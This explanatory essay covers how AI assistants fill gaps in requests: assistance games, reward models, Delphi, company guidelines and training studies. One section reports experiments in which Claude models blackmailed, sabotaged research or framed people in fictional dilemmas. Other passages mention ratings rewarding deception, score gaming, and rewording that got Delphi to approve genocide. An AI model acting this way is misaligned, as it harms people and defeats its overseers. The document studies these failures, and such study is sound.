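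An assistant trained with a standard learning method to help a player build a house did almost nothing. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned not to place any. AssistanceZero learns to predict the player's actions and the rewards, and plans with these predictions. With a simulated player, it raised the completed share of the house from 71% to 80% and cut the player's actions from 200 to 158. Real players also needed fewer actions, and rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one case it built the walls too high, but when the player removed one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

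The assistant did an impressive job of filling in what the players left unsaid. But it had practiced on a collection of house designs, and the test houses, though new to it, came from the same collection, so it had something like common sense about houses. A player who wanted to build something else, such as a giant carrot, would probably have got much less help. The score also covered every block, so it left out nothing the players wanted.

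Ordinary requests don't come from a collection of designs, but a language model's knowledge might take the place of one. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts assistance games to conversation by describing the user's possible intentions in plain sentences. It also accounts for the burden on the user of reading a question, answering it or getting the wrong help, much like the rule for deciding when a question is worth asking. Most assistance games are still impractical to solve exactly, but *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) finds exact solutions for cases where a single step can resolve all the robot's uncertainty, such as when one answer from the user settles what they want.

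When a robot serves several people, they may also have reason to misrepresent what they want. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that this follows from impossibility theorems about voting. Someone who mildly prefers a warm house could claim to be freezing to outweigh a roommate. Fickinger and colleagues study whether people would mislead the robot less if they had to show their preferences through choices that required some sacrifice. The person who claims to be freezing might exaggerate less if they first had to sit in an overheated room for an hour.

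### What ratings pass on

Developers of language models mostly use human ratings, which are simpler. The network that predicts the raters' choices gives each reply a score, *r*, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. For two replies, A and B:

P(rater prefers A) = exp(*r*_A) / [exp(*r*_A) + exp(*r*_B)]

This is the formula for cake and fruit with β set to 1, so it has the same weakness. If raters choose the more confident reply 73% of the time, that reply's score will be 1 higher than the other's. We can't tell from the ratings whether the raters wanted confidence or were misled by it.

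The scores also hide disagreement. If 60% of raters prefer a frank reply and 40% a tactful one, the frank reply scores about 0.4 higher. A model that maximizes the score would be frank with everybody, including the 40% who prefer tact. People disagree about much of common sense too, especially in social matters, so this probably affects many everyday requests.

Laidlaw and colleagues add that ratings can reward deception, because raters sometimes approve of unhelpful answers, and that rating one reply at a time discourages clarifying questions. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person really wants. That advantage is partly theoretical, because designers still have to supply a model of how people behave, and any errors in that model will replace the raters' errors.

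Some critics object to using preferences at all. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most of the papers didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences instead, which risks reducing complicated ideas that depend on culture to a choice between two options. The review builds on a 2024 critique by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who proposed that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected could agree on.

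A choice does not show the reason for it. A rater who always prefers the reply that keeps a friend's secret may value privacy or loyalty, or may just dislike gossip. These motives usually lead to the same choice, but they may lead to different ones if the secret puts the friend in danger. A system that has learned only the choices has little basis for deciding what to do in such cases, which are where a helper most needs to fill a gap.

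*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a deeper objection, that people may not have a utility function to learn. It draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values can't be measured on a common scale. A machine that is unsure which utility function a person has still assumes that there is one. This seems a serious problem when someone is torn between a job abroad and a sick parent, but a helper shouldn't make that choice for them anyway. For everyday choices about things like newspapers and cake, a rough common scale is probably good enough.

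### Delphi

In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington tried to teach a model moral judgment directly. They trained the model, Delphi, on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations, many of them from paid online workers. When people checked its answers to new questions, they approved of 92.1%, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, which had no such training.

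Delphi could handle exceptions that nobody had listed for it. It judged that killing a bear was wrong, that doing so to save your child was okay, and that doing so to please your child was wrong. Much of a helper's job with an incomplete request is to work out when a rule stops applying.

But small changes in wording could reverse Delphi's answers. According to The New York Times, the psychologist Joseph Austerweil asked whether he should kill one person to save 100 others, and Delphi said he should. When he changed the number to 101, it said he shouldn't. People disagree about whether to kill one person to save 100, but nobody thinks saving one more makes it worse. As with the puzzle about Alice's sisters, changing a detail that shouldn't matter exposed a weakness that didn't show in the average score. Other users got Delphi to approve of genocide by adding that it would make everybody happy.

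In 2025 Jiang and colleagues gave a more modest account of Delphi in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, describing it as a system that predicts the moral judgments of people in the United States. They still found that it handled new cases better than ordinary language models, but acknowledged its limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases. They suggested combining judgments learned from people with explicit moral principles. Delphi is much weaker than the models of late 2026, so its mistakes are poor evidence about them, but the way Austerweil tested it would work on any model.

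### Written guidance

AI companies now also describe in ordinary language how they want their models to behave. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to pay attention to people's underlying goals and unstated standards. OpenAI, in the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, asks models to consider the intent and context of an instruction as well as its wording, and to look for the most plausible interpretation.

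The two companies thus want much the same thing from a model interpreting a request, but Anthropic relies more on judgment and explains its reasons at greater length. In one of its examples, an airline forbids Claude to discuss the weather. A new employee would probably guess that the airline wants to avoid seeming to predict delays, and Anthropic wants Claude to give the businesses that deploy it the same benefit of the doubt.

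OpenAI relies more on a chain of command, in which its own rules outrank a developer's instructions, which outrank a user's. It also gives more definite advice about gaps. In a live conversation, the model should ask when a request is unclear enough, but it should state its assumptions and carry on when a wrong guess would do little harm and asking would be a burden. Agents should also stay within an agreed scope that covers which side effects are acceptable. An agent that followed this advice would do much better on UnderSpecBench, where agents often acted on the wrong branch of a project without asking.

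Neither company defines "too literally" or "most plausible" precisely enough for a program to check, and it is hard to see how either could. A reader needs common sense to apply either document, so written guidance can direct a model that already has common sense but can't replace it. Whether the model follows the guidance depends on training.

### Does the training carry over?

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how to train models so that good conduct carries over to new situations. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then gave copies of the model different kinds of extra training, measured in tokens, the pieces of words that models process.

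| Extra training | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar dilemmas (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics in the replies | about 3% |
| More of the same (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Good advice to users who face dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

The last row is the most surprising because the model was trained only to advise users on their dilemmas, yet it behaved better when it faced dilemmas itself. This training needed about one twenty-eighth as much data as the larger set of similar dilemmas, and the model also did better on a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved more often than later models in situations far from its training.

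Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model the reasons for good behavior works better than just showing it the behavior. Their evidence fits this, but other explanations are possible. When they left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to match the constitution, the rate of misconduct rose to 19%, but rewriting could have improved the advice in many ways besides its reasons. A better test would compare two sets of equally good advice, one with the reasons removed.

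They also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well. With a large set of both, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. They don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to game its score when training rewards this.

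OpenAI had less success with a similar approach. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early results in which training on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI made little difference in realistic tests of chat and agents. Anthropic's results may differ because its documents described the character of a particular assistant, which later training reinforced. Another possible reason is that Anthropic measured blackmail in fictional stories, which resemble the training stories more than everyday work does.

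Training against specific problems can also generalize beyond the cases it was developed on. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But these problems already had public tests, and nobody has a comparable list of the ways to misread a request.

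In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey gave a less optimistic view from inside Anthropic, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that the most obvious kind of training carried over badly, but it suggests that their successes are not yet typical and that developers can't reliably predict which training will carry over.

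These experiments also don't show whether such training helps with ordinary gaps in requests. Almost everyone agrees that blackmail is wrong, so a model that commits it probably knows what people value, but knowing which of a user's old photos to keep is a different problem. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving the paired requests in CORE-100 and the vague instructions in UnderSpecBench to both the original model and the one trained on advice, then comparing the results.

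### Missing the fact in a moral dilemma

Filling a gap takes facts as well as values, and a model may consider one and miss the other. For *Common Sense vs. Morality*, Purkayastha, Kushare and colleagues (2026) wrote 802 short stories with the help of a language model. Each contains a moral dilemma and something that can't be true, such as moonlight on the night of a new moon or a kindergartner with a full beard. The stories make up a benchmark, CoMoral, which tests whether a model mentions the contradiction when it answers the question at the end of the story.

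Llama 8B, the best of ten small models, pointed out the contradiction in 26% of the stories. With an added instruction to point out any logical contradictions, the rate rose to 85%. The model evidently had most of the relevant facts but didn't use them when responding to the dilemma, much like the models that calculated how many trips it would take to carry sand in a funnel.

Purkayastha and colleagues suggest that training in values may be overriding common sense. Their experiment can't show this because they tested only models that had already had such training, and didn't test the same models before it. A simpler explanation is that the models answered the question they were asked. Their instructions were to answer "in short", which gave them little reason to mention the phase of the moon.

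Some of the contradictions are also doubtful. One is snow in a desert, but it snows in the Gobi. Some of the published figures can't be right as reported. Qwen 7B supposedly detected 13.5% of contradictions overall, but only 5.7% of those involving the narrator and 7.8% of those involving another character. An overall rate can't be higher than both of the rates it combines. The two figures add up to 13.5%, so they may be shares of all the stories.

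Without a hint, every model noticed fewer contradictions about the narrator than about other characters (22% versus 30% for Llama 8B). Purkayastha and colleagues think that models treat a narrator as an authority, perhaps because narrators in their training data seldom contradict themselves. If larger models do this too, it matters for everyday requests, because the user is usually the narrator. For example, if someone asks how to apologize for missing a dinner on February 30, the system should question the date before helping with the apology.
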